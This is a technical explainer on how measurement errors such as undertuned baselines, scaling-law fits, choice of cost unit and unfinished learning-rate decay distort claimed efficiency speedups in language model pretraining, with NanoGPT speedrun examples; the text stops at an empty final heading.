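# How Measurement Errors Inflate Claimed Efficiency Gains in Language Model Training

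## What a speedup claim says and how the number is calculated

Researchers keep publishing ways to train large language models with less compute, including new training algorithms, new model architectures and better filters for the training text. They usually state the benefit as a speedup, which is the compute the existing method (the baseline) needs to reach a given quality, divided by the compute the new method needs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines an algorithm as two times better than another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. Some papers call this ratio a compute multiplier or a compute-equivalent gain.

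Speedup figures for optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training, can change substantially when they are re-measured. The usual optimizer for language models is AdamW, and a series of papers has proposed replacements. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) lists the speedups those papers claimed over AdamW: 2 for Sophia, MARS, Muon and several others, 1.4 for Soap, and 3 for Dion. It then re-tests ten alternatives, including Sophia, MARS, Muon and Soap, against an AdamW baseline tuned with equal care. None exceeded 1.4, and on the largest models tested, with 1.2 billion parameters, the best speedup was about 1.1. The earlier papers' measurements of their own methods may have been quite accurate, but a speedup is a ratio, so it also depends on how well the baseline performs.

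### Pretraining, loss and the optimizer

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model and, for most models so far, the most expensive. The developer trains a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Later stages, chiefly reinforcement learning, teach the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that these stages do not affect the loss at the end of pretraining. A speedup measured by pretraining loss therefore covers only the first stage.

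Loss measures how badly a model predicts text kept out of training. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens in the text. The unit is nats per token, and lower is better. A loss of 2.7 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 15. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 15. Per-token losses aren't comparable between models that split text into tokens differently, so those comparisons use bits per byte, which is the total loss over a text, in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes.

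During training, the program repeatedly computes which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and the optimizer uses this information to update the parameters. AdamW calculates the update separately for each parameter, while Muon transforms the update to each matrix of parameters as a whole. The learning rate sets how large the changes are. A rate that is too low wastes compute, and one that is too high makes training unstable. Most runs lower the rate towards zero at the end. The learning rate is one of the hyperparameters, the settings someone must choose before the run starts.

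The simplest measure of training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), which is roughly 6ND for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens.

### The scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to this pattern. The standard one comes from a 2022 study at DeepMind that produced a model named Chinchilla:

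L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the error due to finite model size, and the third is the error due to finite data. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the only part that a better method can remove.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of the original training runs from a published graph and refitted the law. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 520 million parameters and 10.4 billion training tokens, this gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.448 + 0.452 = 2.717, of which 0.90 is reducible.

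That example uses 20 tokens per parameter because, under the refitted law, a ratio of about 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. The Chinchilla ratio is the number of training tokens as a multiple of this compute-optimal amount, so a model at 8 times Chinchilla was trained on about 160 tokens per parameter. If the split between model size and training tokens stays optimal while the compute budget C grows, both error terms shrink together and reducible loss falls as C^(-αβ/(α+β)). With the refitted values the exponent is -0.178, the figure that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also gives for Chinchilla. Doubling the compute therefore removes only about 12% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes nearly 50 times the compute.

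For a model of one fixed size, E and the model-size term are both constants, and the law collapses to one variable:

L(D) = aD^(-b) + c

Here c is the lowest loss that a model of this size can reach with unlimited data. For the 520-million-parameter example it is 2.266, well above E.

### From a loss to a speedup

Wen and colleagues use the one-variable form, and their procedure is typical:

1. Train the baseline on several amounts of data and fit a, b and c to its final losses.
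2. Train the new method on some amount of data, D_new, and record its final loss, L_new.
3. Find the amount of data at which the baseline's curve reaches L_new. Solving the formula gives D_base = (a/(L_new − c))^(1/b).
4. Divide D_base by D_new.

Suppose a new optimizer brings the 520-million-parameter model to a loss of 2.687 on 10.4 billion tokens, where the baseline reaches 2.717. The baseline's curve reaches 2.687 at about 12.5 billion tokens, so the speedup is 12.5/10.4, or 1.2. Researchers usually calculate this from the curve, without training the baseline on 12.5 billion tokens.

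The same steps work for compute instead of data. Call the baseline's reducible loss R and the gap between the two methods g. With m times the budget, the baseline's reducible loss would be R × m^(-0.178). Setting that equal to R − g gives

m = (R/(R − g))^(1/0.178)

The same improvement in loss gives a larger speedup when R is smaller. If the gap g is 0.03 nats and R is 0.9, then R/(R − g) is 1.034, and raising it to the power 5.6 gives a speedup of 1.2. If R is 0.2, the ratio is 1.176 and the speedup is 2.5. Under the refitted law, R is 0.9 for the 520-million-parameter model above, at about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, and 0.2 for a model with 35 billion parameters and 700 billion tokens, at about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

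A method with a constant speedup of 1.2 must therefore show a smaller loss gap as models grow, down to about 0.007 nats at the larger of these two sizes. If two loss curves converge, that alone doesn't show that the speedup is shrinking. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) converts its losses into baseline training steps because equal loss gaps correspond to different compute gaps, depending on the difficulty of the text and the size of the model.

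### What an error in the floor does

R is the measured loss minus E, which cannot be measured and is estimated in the fit along with the other parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for their estimate of E. In the large-model case, where the baseline's loss is 2.017, lowering E by 0.03 while keeping the exponent fixed reduces the speedup from 2.5 to 2.2, and raising E by 0.03 increases it to 3.0. In the small-model case, the same shifts change only the second decimal of the speedup.

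In a real fit, a wrong floor also shifts the exponent, which partly offsets the error. The original Chinchilla fit had a floor of 1.6934 and coefficients that imply a compute exponent of 0.155. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it matched the data poorly, largely because the fitting program had stopped too early. An older law, published by Jared Kaplan and others in 2020, has no floor and an exponent of 0.057. The three laws convert a gap of 0.03 as follows.

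| Curve for the baseline | Floor | Exponent | Speedup at loss 2.717 | Speedup at loss 2.017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 0.178 | 1.21 | 2.49 |
| Original Chinchilla fit | 1.6934 | 0.155 | 1.21 | 1.87 |
| 2020 law | none | 0.057 | 1.22 | 1.30 |

The 2020 law describes different text, so its row illustrates a type of curve rather than a competing measurement. The slope of the baseline's curve at the point of comparison determines the speedup. The three slopes are nearly equal around a loss of 2.7, but they diverge at lower losses, where the floor makes up more of the remaining loss. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* uses a curve without a floor because such a curve gives an answer for every positive loss, whereas a curve with a floor gives none once the new method's loss falls below the floor. The table shows how omitting the floor changes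 the speedup at lower losses.

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds every fit of nearly equal quality instead of just one. On artificial data, estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 74.6 between two fits whose errors were both within 1% of the best possible. On four published sets of training runs, alternative fits matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's fit, yet the implied compute differed by factors of 14 to 146. These differences arise at around 300 times the largest budget in the data. Finding a speedup of 1.2 means extending the baseline's curve only 20% past a budget that somebody has run, and the curves differ little over that range. The problem is much more serious when researchers project small-scale results to the largest models.

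Part of the problem is easy to fix. Two methods that predict the same tokens of the same test text have the same floor, so their curves should share one E. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares two designs for models that handle both images and text, and fits both with a common floor. It then refits with higher and lower floors and shows how much the exponents change, along with the budget at which the two designs perform equally well. Few speedup claims include such a check. Some other doubts about the law have turned out to matter less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the fitted coefficients hardly change under three different ways of counting Chinchilla's parameters.

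### Reading the speedup off a ladder

For each method, other papers train a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size that all follow one rule. Instead of fitting a formula, they join the baseline's points with straight lines and find where the line reaches the new method's loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) does this for optimizers, and *LeRoPE* (2026) does it for a change in how a model encodes the position of words.

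The calculation doesn't use a floor, but interpolating with straight lines overstates the speedup. The true curve lies below a straight line between two of its points, so interpolation makes the baseline look worse than it is. *LeRoPE* acknowledges this effect where the gaps between points are wide. If the points were a factor of ten apart on a logarithmic compute axis, the speedup of 1.21 in the example would come out as 1.26, and the speedup of 2.5 as 2.8.

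For the largest model, the error changes sign. A new method that beats the baseline at this size has a lower loss than any baseline run, so there is no second baseline point to draw a line to. Both papers instead extend the line through the last two baseline points. The true curve is flattening, so the extended line is too steep and the baseline seems to catch up sooner than it would. The same two examples would come out as 1.16 and 2.0. Readers tend to remember the figure for the largest model, and this method tends to make it too low unless someone trains the baseline for longer.

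### Three claims that sound alike

When loss is plotted against compute, a speedup is the horizontal distance between two curves, which shows how much less compute one method needs to reach the same loss. "Lower loss for the same compute" describes the vertical distance. Both claims can be true and well measured, but the vertical distance has to be converted into a speedup by a method like those above, because the percentage reduction in loss generally differs from the percentage reduction in compute. In the first worked example, the loss fell by 1.1% and the speedup was 1.2.

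Some reports of lower loss compare models without holding any budget fixed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse 13 OpenAI models on the same held-out text. The loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Their graph plots loss against release date. Larger budgets and better methods both lower the loss, so a speedup can't be calculated from the graph alone.

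The third claim is that a method reaches the same benchmark score, rather than the same loss, with less compute. Sometimes benchmark scores are the only option. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Because the training text varied, loss on any one test text would have favoured whichever collection resembled it. They instead used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, and found a gain of 12.0 times from better data and 3.7 times from better models.

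A speedup figure depends on the benchmark as much as on the method. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits curves of accuracy against compute and sorts accuracy into bins. In each bin, it divides the baseline's average compute by the new method's to get a multiplier. One filter for training data, DCLM-Baseline, had a multiplier of 10.2 over unfiltered text on the easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions. With the same pool of text, its multiplier was only 1.2 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. With a second pool, the multipliers were 3.2 on the ARC questions and 1.1 on HellaSwag. A paper could report any of these four multipliers as "the" speedup without stating anything false.

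A speedup measured by loss also doesn't guarantee a speedup measured by benchmark scores. When Wen and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models at 8 times the Chinchilla ratio, Muon kept its speedup of about 1.1 in loss, but its average score over ten benchmarks was 66.98, compared with 67.15 for AdamW.

### Errors in both directions

A claimed speedup can also be wrong for reasons other than the conversion. The comparison may use a misleading measure of the resources used, stop runs before the learning rate has decayed, give the baseline poor hyperparameters, or use model sizes and training lengths that favor one method. It may also extrapolate from small models, use training and test data that overlap or are mismatched, or select for chance differences. Most of the well-known cases inflate the gain, since the people who run the comparison usually hope to see one.

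Some errors hide a gain instead of inflating it. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several established techniques on small models at two scales. The techniques they class as compute-dependent, which should help mainly at high compute, made the smaller models worse but matched the baseline as size increased. The experiment does not show the eventual benefit, but a team that tested only at the smaller scale would have rejected these techniques. Poor hyperparameters can also hurt the new method as easily as the old one. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that the family of optimizers that includes Muon keeps its advantage over Adam, a close relative of AdamW, when settings carry over properly from small models to large ones. This seems at odds with the decline to 1.1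 that Wen and colleagues measured, since they also adjusted the settings to the size of the model.

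## Choosing what to count as cost

A speedup is one cost divided by another. Researchers measure cost in training steps, tokens, FLOPs, hours or money. A step is one update of the model's parameters, computed from one batch of text. The same two runs can give quite different speedups depending on the unit.

Take the 520-million-parameter model from the previous section, trained on 10.4 billion tokens in 20,000 steps. Suppose each step takes one second on a machine that rents for $24 an hour. Suppose also that a new optimizer reaches the same loss in 30% fewer steps, but its extra arithmetic makes each step take 15% longer.

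| Unit | Baseline | New optimizer | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 20,000 | 14,000 | 1.43 |
| Tokens | 10.4 billion | 7.28 billion | 1.43 |
| FLOPs, estimated as 6ND | 3.24 × 10^19 | 2.27 × 10^19 | 1.43 |
| FLOPs, including the optimizer's extra work | 3.24 × 10^19 | 2.61 × 10^19 | 1.24 |
| Wall-clock time | 5.6 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.24 |
| Money | $133 | $107 | 1.24 |
| Money, with ten tuning runs for the new optimizer | $133 | $1,181 | 0.11 |

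If a method cuts the number of steps by a fraction s and makes each step take a fraction c longer, the speedup is 1/((1 − s)(1 + c)). A 30% saving in steps disappears once each step takes 43% longer. The tuning runs in the last row are different because a team does them once, not for every training run.

### Steps, tokens and FLOPs

Counting steps favours any method that does more work per step, and the simplest way to do more work is to enlarge the batch. If a method doubles the batch and then needs 40% fewer steps, its speedup is 1.67 measured in steps. But it has processed 20% more tokens, so its speedup measured in tokens is 0.83. If spare GPUs are available, the larger batch may take no longer per step, in which case the step count is a fair guide to how long training takes but not to how much money it costs.

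Counting training tokens corrects for batch size but leaves out text that the model processes but doesn't train on. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) examined several such methods, including selective backprop, which computes the model's loss on a large set of candidate examples and then trains mainly on those with the highest loss. Computing a loss takes only a forward pass, which is about a third of the arithmetic of training on the same text. If the method scores three candidates for each one it keeps, it does the equivalent of five forward passes per training example, even if it reuses the kept example's forward pass, while ordinary training does the equivalent of three. It must therefore cut training tokens by 40% just to use the same compute as ordinary training, and a paper that counted only those tokens would report a speedup of 1.67 with no compute saved.

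FLOPs would capture the extra passes, but many papers estimate them as 6ND instead of counting them. This estimate assumes two operations per parameter and token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. It omits part of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one, because comparing tokens with each other takes arithmetic but no parameters. In a standard model that represents each token by d numbers and reads s tokens at a time, these comparisons add roughly s/(12d) to the 6ND estimate. For the smallest GPT-2 model, with d = 768 and s = 1,024, that is 11%. If a new method lengthens the context to 8,192 tokens, the addition grows to 89% while 6ND stays the same. 6ND also doesn't reflect the compute a method saves by restricting attention to nearby tokens.

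Even a complete FLOP count doesn't measure time. Kaddour and colleagues point out that it leaves out how much of the work can run in parallel and how long it takes to move data through memory and between processors. It also counts an 8-bit multiplication the same as a 16-bit one, although recent GPUs do the 8-bit one faster. But FLOPs don't depend on the machine or the programmer's skill, so they are the natural unit for scaling laws and for comparisons between papers.

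### Wall-clock time and reference system time

Wall-clock time includes time spent on memory traffic and communication, which a FLOP count omits. But it varies with the hardware, the software version and the quality of the code. Kaddour and colleagues note that it fluctuates even on one machine, for instance because of background processes or changes in the processor's clock rate.

Records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, show some of this variation. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the records since January 2025. One was timed at 176 seconds, then at 179.8 seconds after the organisers changed the timing rules, and at 180.8 seconds with a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training. The training method was the same each time, but the times differed by up to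 2.7%. Most of the later records improved on their predecessors by less than that.

A method's measured benefit also depends on how much effort has gone into programming it. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes adding an adjustable gate to a variant of attention, which let a run finish 30 steps earlier and cut the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds. In a later record, an algebraically equivalent rewrite of the same variant saved another 0.3 seconds, so a comparison made before the rewrite would have understated the method's benefit.

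Whether a change helps can depend on the unit of measurement. The speedrun's contributors moved the loss calculation to a less precise 16-bit format. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* explains that this speeds up the forward pass with a minimal increase in loss. The change therefore saved time, although it is slightly harmful when measured per step or per token.

Kaddour and colleagues proposed reference system time to make training times comparable across machines. The researcher chooses a reference machine with fixed software versions, measures the average time per step on it, and multiplies that average by the number of steps in the actual run, which can take place on any hardware. For the optimizer in the table, the result would be 14,000 steps × 1.15 seconds per step = 16,100 seconds, whether the training cluster took three hours or nine. Kaddour and colleagues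 averaged the time of 1,000 steps, using an Nvidia RTX 3090 as the reference for one type of model and an A100 for another.

This removes the noise from shared and mismatched hardware, but the measured speedup still depends on the reference machine. If the new optimizer's extra work adds 15% to a step on one GPU and 50% on another, its speedup is 1.24 with the first as the reference and 0.95 with the second. The method also doesn't correct for slow code, which is slow on the reference machine too. Steps that vary in length have to be timed separately. Layer stacking, for example, starts with a shallow model and copies its layers to make a deeper one, so each depth needs its own timing. The paper's reference systems were single GPUs, so its timings leave out the communication between GPUs that takes up part of every step in a large run. A many-GPU reference system would include it, but few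 other groups could then reproduce the timing.

### The overhead of matrix-based optimizers

Matrix-based optimizers such as Muon are the most common example of methods that take fewer training steps but do more computation in each. Muon puts each update through five rounds of matrix multiplication. For a matrix with sides m and n, where m is the shorter, each round takes at most 6m²n operations. Training the same matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6mnB operations, so the five rounds increase the computation per step by a fraction of at most 5m/B.

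In an early version of the speedrun, m was 768 and a batch held about 524,000 tokens, so the bound is 0.7%. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024), the speedrun's code and documentation, reports a measured overhead of under 2% of wall-clock time. With good code and batches of this size, Muon's overhead is well below the 10% often allowed for matrix-based optimizers. With a batch of 32,000 tokens, the same formula gives 12%, which is one reason small experiments can make these optimizers look worse than they would in a large run.

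Poor code can also make the overhead much larger. In October 2024 a contributor divided Muon's work among the eight GPUs, and the record fell from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes. If that change explains the whole difference, the earlier code had made every run 16% longer. Jordan and colleagues estimate that Muon needs about 1.5 times less data than Adam in this setting, which gives a speedup of about 1.47 with the better code and 1.27 with the earlier code.

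### Costs outside the run

A count in any of these units can leave out work done before or alongside the run. Filtering training data with a model is a common example. Suppose a filter keeps the best tenth of a pool of text, and the 520-million-parameter model then reaches the baseline's loss with half the training compute. The filter must score 104 billion tokens to supply the 10.4 billion used in training. A filter with 100 million parameters needs about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, compared with 3.2 × 10^19 for the training run. Counting both lowers the speedup from 2 to 1.2.

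The same filter would add only about 1% to the training compute of the previous section's larger example, which has 35 billion parameters and 700 billion training tokens. The compute needed for filtering grows with the amount of text but not with the size of the model trained on it. A small experiment that counts this compute can therefore understate how much filtering would benefit a large run.

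Leaving out the compute used by a teacher model is harder to justify. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the predictions of a larger one (the teacher). If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, producing its predictions takes about 3.3 times as much compute as training the student on the same text, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. A company that already built the teacher as a product can reasonably leave out that training compute, but a paper should include it if it proposes distillation as a way to build a model from scratch with less compute.

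The search for good settings can take far more compute than the run that benefits from it. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents worked for two weeks to improve the optimizer on a speedrun track that counts steps. They used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 H200 GPU-hours, and lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. *modded nanoGPT WR* mentions dozens of failed experiments behind its 0.6-second saving.

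Leaving such costs out is legitimate when many runs will use the result. The number of runs needed to recover a one-off cost is that cost divided by the saving per run. In the table above, the ten tuning runs cost $1,073 and each later run saves $26, so the new optimizer saves money overall from the 42nd run. A single run of 700,000 H200 hours would save as much compute as the agents' search used, provided that the 2% carried over to a model of that size, but training one small model would not.

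A comparison can also leave out a cost that is the same for both methods. If the baseline and the new method each get 50 tuning runs, comparing only their final runs is fair, but it isn't fair if only the new method was tuned. A paper should still report any cost it leaves out, so that readers who would spread that cost over fewer training runs can calculate their own cost per run.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

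The speedrun shows what happens when many people optimize one unit very hard. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 GPUs to train a model until its loss on FineWeb, a collection of web text, is at most 3.28 nats per token. A reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, reached that loss in 45 minutes in May 2024. The rules that Jordan and colleagues published in early 2025 forbid changes to the streams of training and test tokens, and require enough repeated runs to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss meets the target. They also ban certain compiler settings but allow nearly everything else.

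The ban on compiler settings came from a dispute over which time to count. The official time excludes compilation, which translates the code into efficient GPU instructions and took about five minutes when training itself took three. One setting cut timed training by about 3 seconds but added about 25 minutes of untimed compilation, which would have taken 500 runs to recover. The official time also excludes a warm-up of the GPU code on dummy data, though the organisers began counting ten early training steps that had previously been untimed.

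The choice of unit determined which ideas contestants pursued. One contestant reached 2.77 minutes in January 2025 with a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. This tokenizer had almost half the usual vocabulary but covered as much text per token. Jordan and colleagues list the run as outside the rules and explain that the smaller vocabulary saved arithmetic at the model's input and output but did not make the run more data-efficient.

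By March 2026 the record was 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than the starting point. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records set by then according to where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0 and new inventions for 1.6. Much of the 31-fold gain therefore came from updating an outdated baseline.

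In September 2026 a single record cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.7. It combined at least six changes, which would score differently in other units:

- A smaller number of layers reduces arithmetic, as does an approximation that considers only some of the vocabulary early in training.
- Wider use of 8-bit numbers leaves the FLOP count alone but speeds up each operation. So does recording the GPU's instructions once and replaying them at every step.
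- A new set of optimizer changes can reduce the number of steps.
- A lookup table for short sequences of tokens, with 84.6 million rows, adds a great many parameters but little arithmetic, because each token uses only a few rows. Including the table in N would make 6ND far too high.

With everything bundled into one record, the time alone doesn't reveal how much each change contributed.

#### The n-gram record

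On October 28, 2026, Brunborg reported a time of 6.7 seconds, about a sixth of the previous record. The method gives the model hints from a lookup table that records which tokens followed each n-gram (a sequence of n tokens) in a corpus of 37 billion tokens. At each position in a text, the program looks up the most recent tokens and gives the model their most common continuations. The model learns during training how much weight to give these hints.

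Long matches are rare but reliable. The test text includes a line from *The Merchant of Venice*, "If you prick us, do we not bleed?", and passages from *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation. Each occurs only one to five times in the corpus, so the network itself most likely never trained on them. Without hints, a model has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on such passages, so it typically gives the right token a probability of 1% to 3%. With hints, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19, or a probability of 83% to 97%. Brunborg says most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary text, such as stock phrases and advertisements.

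Hints save so much time because the target is an average over all tokens. If hints lowered the loss on a fifth of the tokens to 0.3, the network could average 4.0 on the rest and still meet the target of 3.28. A small network reaches 4.0 very early in training. Without the table, the network from the 6.7-second run would almost certainly miss the target by a wide margin.

Brunborg built the table on the machine's CPUs, which earlier runs had left mostly idle, and worked hard to make the construction fast. The 6.7 seconds probably include the construction time, since there would be little reason to speed it up otherwise. Using the idle CPUs is a real saving in time and money, because anyone who rents the GPUs also pays for the CPUs.

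The new run is about 400 times faster than the original 45-minute run, but it draws on at least 3.7 times as much text. The original used 10 billion training tokens, and by February 2025 contestants needed only 0.73 billion, whereas the new run's hint corpus alone has 37 billion. It is up to the contest's organisers to decide whether this respects the rule against changing the training data. Brunborg calls the time a world record, but a record is official only once the organisers have merged it into the project's code, where readers can check its status.

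For larger models, the result is evidence that a lookup that takes little compute can replace some of what a network would otherwise memorise, but not that a large training run could be six times faster. A run that lasts a few seconds can train on only a tiny part of the available text, so a table built from 50 times as much text adds a great deal. The 35-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need a table built from 35 trillion tokens to have the same advantage, and the model would have memorised more of the common phrases by itself. The table might still help with rare passages, since Brunborg cites research showing that models learn little from text they see only once. The model also needs its table whenever anyone uses it after training. At two bytes per token, the corpus is 74 gigabytes, compared with about a quarter of a gigabyte for a 124-million-parameter network.

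Other speedrun techniques have carried over to larger models. METR notes that Muon, which entered the contest as its third record, was later used in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Jordan and colleagues also scaled their October 2024 method up to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the corresponding GPT-2 model on the HellaSwag benchmark for $233, compared with $576 for the earlier reproduction, a 2.5-fold reduction in cost. On the small model, that month's code was about 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the starting point. The two figures use different units and targets, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gain was lost with size.

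## Letting every run finish its learning-rate decay

A comparison that counts resources fairly still gives the wrong speedup if one of the two runs hasn't finished. Most runs end with a cooldown, in which the learning rate falls towards zero and the loss drops quickly. In the example below, that drop looks like a 3.6x speedup, although the two runs differ only in their schedule. Wen and colleagues re-tested new optimizers and found real speedups of at most 1.4x, so the error from an unfinished baseline can easily be larger than the effect being measured.

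### Why loss drops during the cooldown

Each update reflects only one batch of text, so its direction is partly noise. Researchers often picture the loss as a valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downhill. A high learning rate moves the weights along the valley quickly but lets the noise bounce them up the walls. The measured loss is the height of the floor plus the weights' height above it. When the learning rate falls, the bounces shrink and the weights settle toward the floor.

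The same trade-off appears in a standard bound that Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, use to motivate their experiments. It covers the simplest optimizer, plain stochastic gradient descent, on a bowl-shaped loss with a constant learning rate η. After t steps, the expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most

(1 − ημ)^t × ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² + ησ²

Here θ₀ is the starting point, θ* the best set of weights, μ the curvature of the bowl and σ² the variance of the noise. The starting-point term shrinks with every step, and faster when the learning rate η is higher. If ημ is 0.001, less than 0.005% of it remains after 10,000 steps. The noise term ησ² stays the same however long the run is, and only a lower η reduces it. It is therefore better to start with a high learning rate and finish with a low one.

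The bowl picture describes language model training surprisingly well, even though the real losses aren't bowl-shaped. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) shows that a theoretical bound for bowl-shaped losses has the same sudden drop during cooldown as real loss curves, and that the drop comes from the term that grows with the learning rate. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) saved a model's weights before and after a cooldown and measured the loss at points on the straight line between them. The loss fell smoothly along the line, as it should if the cooldown only lowers the model into a basin it had already reached.

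In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) repeated cooldowns from one checkpoint with the data in different orders. Keeping the learning rate high for longer made the resulting models vary more. Cutting it early made them vary less, but their average loss was further from what longer training could reach. The best cooldowns fell between these extremes.

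### Cosine, linear and warmup-stable-decay

Nearly all schedules begin with a warmup, in which the learning rate climbs from zero to its peak over the first few percent of the run. The cosine schedule, used for GPT-3, Chinchilla and the first two generations of Llama, then lowers the rate along half a cosine wave, usually to 10% of the peak. A linear schedule lowers it in a straight line, sometimes to 10% and sometimes to zero. Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) holds the rate constant for most of the run and then lowers it over roughly the last fifth.

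| Learning rate as a share of its peak, ignoring warmup | Halfway | At 80% of the run | At 90% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to 10% | 55% | 19% | 12% | 10% |
| Linear to zero | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| WSD with a 20% cooldown | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Cosine and linear schedules require the developer to fix the length of the run in advance. A model halfway through a cosine run still has more than half its peak learning rate, so its loss is well above that of a run planned to end at that point. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained each model size with schedules of four different lengths in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the study that produced Chinchilla. At every compute budget they examined, the lowest loss came from a run in the last 15% of its schedule.

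WSD lets the developer choose the run length later, because a cooldown can start from any checkpoint in the constant phase. Hägele and colleagues compared it with cosine decay to 10% of the peak learning rate on a 210-million-parameter model and found almost identical final losses. The best constant rate was about half the best cosine peak, so reusing the cosine learning rate would have put WSD at a disadvantage. Lengthening the cooldown helped until it reached about 20% of the run. In a run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown of 10,000 steps was nearly enough to match cosine.

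### A finished run against an unfinished baseline

Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on 12.1 billion tokens, about 20 tokens per parameter, under several learning-rate schedules. At the same peak learning rate, the final loss was 2.573 with linear decay to zero and 2.768 with a constant rate. The constant-rate run can stand in for a baseline checkpoint taken before its cooldown, so the difference shows how large the error can get.

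Suppose a paper presented the decayed run as a new method and the constant-rate run as the baseline. The gap is 0.195 nats. With the floor of 1.817 from the refitted Chinchilla law, the baseline's reducible loss is 0.951, and the conversion formula from the first section gives

m = (0.951/(0.951 − 0.195))^(1/0.178) = 3.6

The true speedup is 1, since the optimizer, model and data were the same. The scaling law's loss floor was fitted to different text, but lowering it by 0.1 to make the law agree with the finished run still gives a false speedup of 3.2. When each schedule uses its own best peak learning rate, the loss is 2.711 at the constant rate and 2.571 with decay, and the false speedup is 2.6.

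Reading the speedup off the baseline's own training curve can make the error larger, because that curve is very flat late in a run. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that the late loss of a 472-million-parameter model falls roughly as the number of steps to the power −0.035. At that slope, lowering the loss from 2.768 to 2.573 would take (2.768/2.573)^(1/0.035), or about eight times as many steps. Eight is only a rough figure, because the slope comes from a different training setup. A graph with one finished and one unfinished curve makes it easy to read the speedup this way.

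As Kaddour and colleagues explain, papers that compare a finished run with an unfinished one usually do so by accident, because they schedule the learning rate by steps but compare losses by time. Take the 520-million-parameter baseline from earlier, whose steps last one second each, and a new method that skips some layers, which shortens each step by 25%. Both run for 20,000 steps and lower the learning rate according to the step count. The new method finishes after 4.2 hours. At that point the baseline is at step 15,000, with its cosine schedule still at 23% of the peak rate, so a graph of loss against time makes the baseline look slow.

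A fair comparison uses a baseline planned for 15,000 steps from the outset. By the refitted law, that baseline would finish at a loss of about 2.77. The new method saves time only if it ends below that, regardless of the longer baseline's loss at 4.2 hours. Kaddour and colleagues propose fixing a budget, scheduling the learning-rate decay in the same unit as the budget, and measuring each method only when its budget runs out.

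A team can also understate its method's gain by comparing an intermediate checkpoint of its own run with a finished baseline. Comparing two runs that were both stopped early is also unreliable, because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross during the decay.

### Decay to zero against decay to 10%

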